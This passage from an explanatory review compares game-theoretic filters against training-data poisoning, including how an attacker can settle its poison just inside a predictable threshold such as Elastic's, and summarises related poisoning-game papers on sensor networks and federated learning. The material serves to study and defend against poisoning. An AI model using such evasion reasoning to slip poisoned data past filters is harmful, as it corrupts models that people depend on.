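The test of these rules used 600 examples in six classes, with an attack ratio of 40%. A model trained on clean data was 96.8% accurate. Under attack, accuracy was 95.5% without a filter, and two fixed thresholds lowered it to 95.1% and 94.9%. Tit-for-tat reached 96.1%, and two versions of Elastic reached 95.6% and 95.7%. In separate clustering tests with very little poison, not filtering worked best, which fits the case where a filter does more harm than it prevents.

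The comparison favors the new rules, however, because the filters faced different attackers. One of the fixed thresholds faced an attacker that knew it exactly and placed its poison one percentile inside it. The attacker facing Elastic followed a set formula instead of looking for the best response. Elastic is fully predictable, since the next threshold depends only on a public rule and the attacker's last poison position. With the threshold based at the 95th percentile and the stronger version of Elastic, an attacker that always stayed just inside the next threshold would settle near the 94th percentile, while the experiment's attacker would settle near the 91st. A secret random adjustment in each round would make the threshold harder to predict, but Fu and colleagues don't test one.

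### When attacks cost something

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) applies the same kind of game to sensors that discard some measurements and pool the rest, and computes random strategies for both sides. In one setting, the network still reached the wrong decision 11% of the time when both sides played their best strategies.

*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) studies whether to defend at all when vehicles train a shared model. Unlike in Ou and Samavi's game, attacking uses resources, so fixed choices can be stable. For example, if an attack is worth the resources even against the defense, and the defense prevents enough harm to justify the resources it uses, the attacker always attacks and the defender always defends.

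Randomizing is useful when an attack is worthwhile only against an undefended model. Suppose an attack uses resources worth 4 and gains the attacker 6 if the model is undefended but only 2 if it is defended. If the defender secretly defends half the time, the attacker gains 4 on average and breaks even. If the defender defends slightly more often, the attacker loses on average. In the threshold game, however, adding poison uses no resources, so the attacker gains from attacking whenever poison inside the strictest threshold does any harm.
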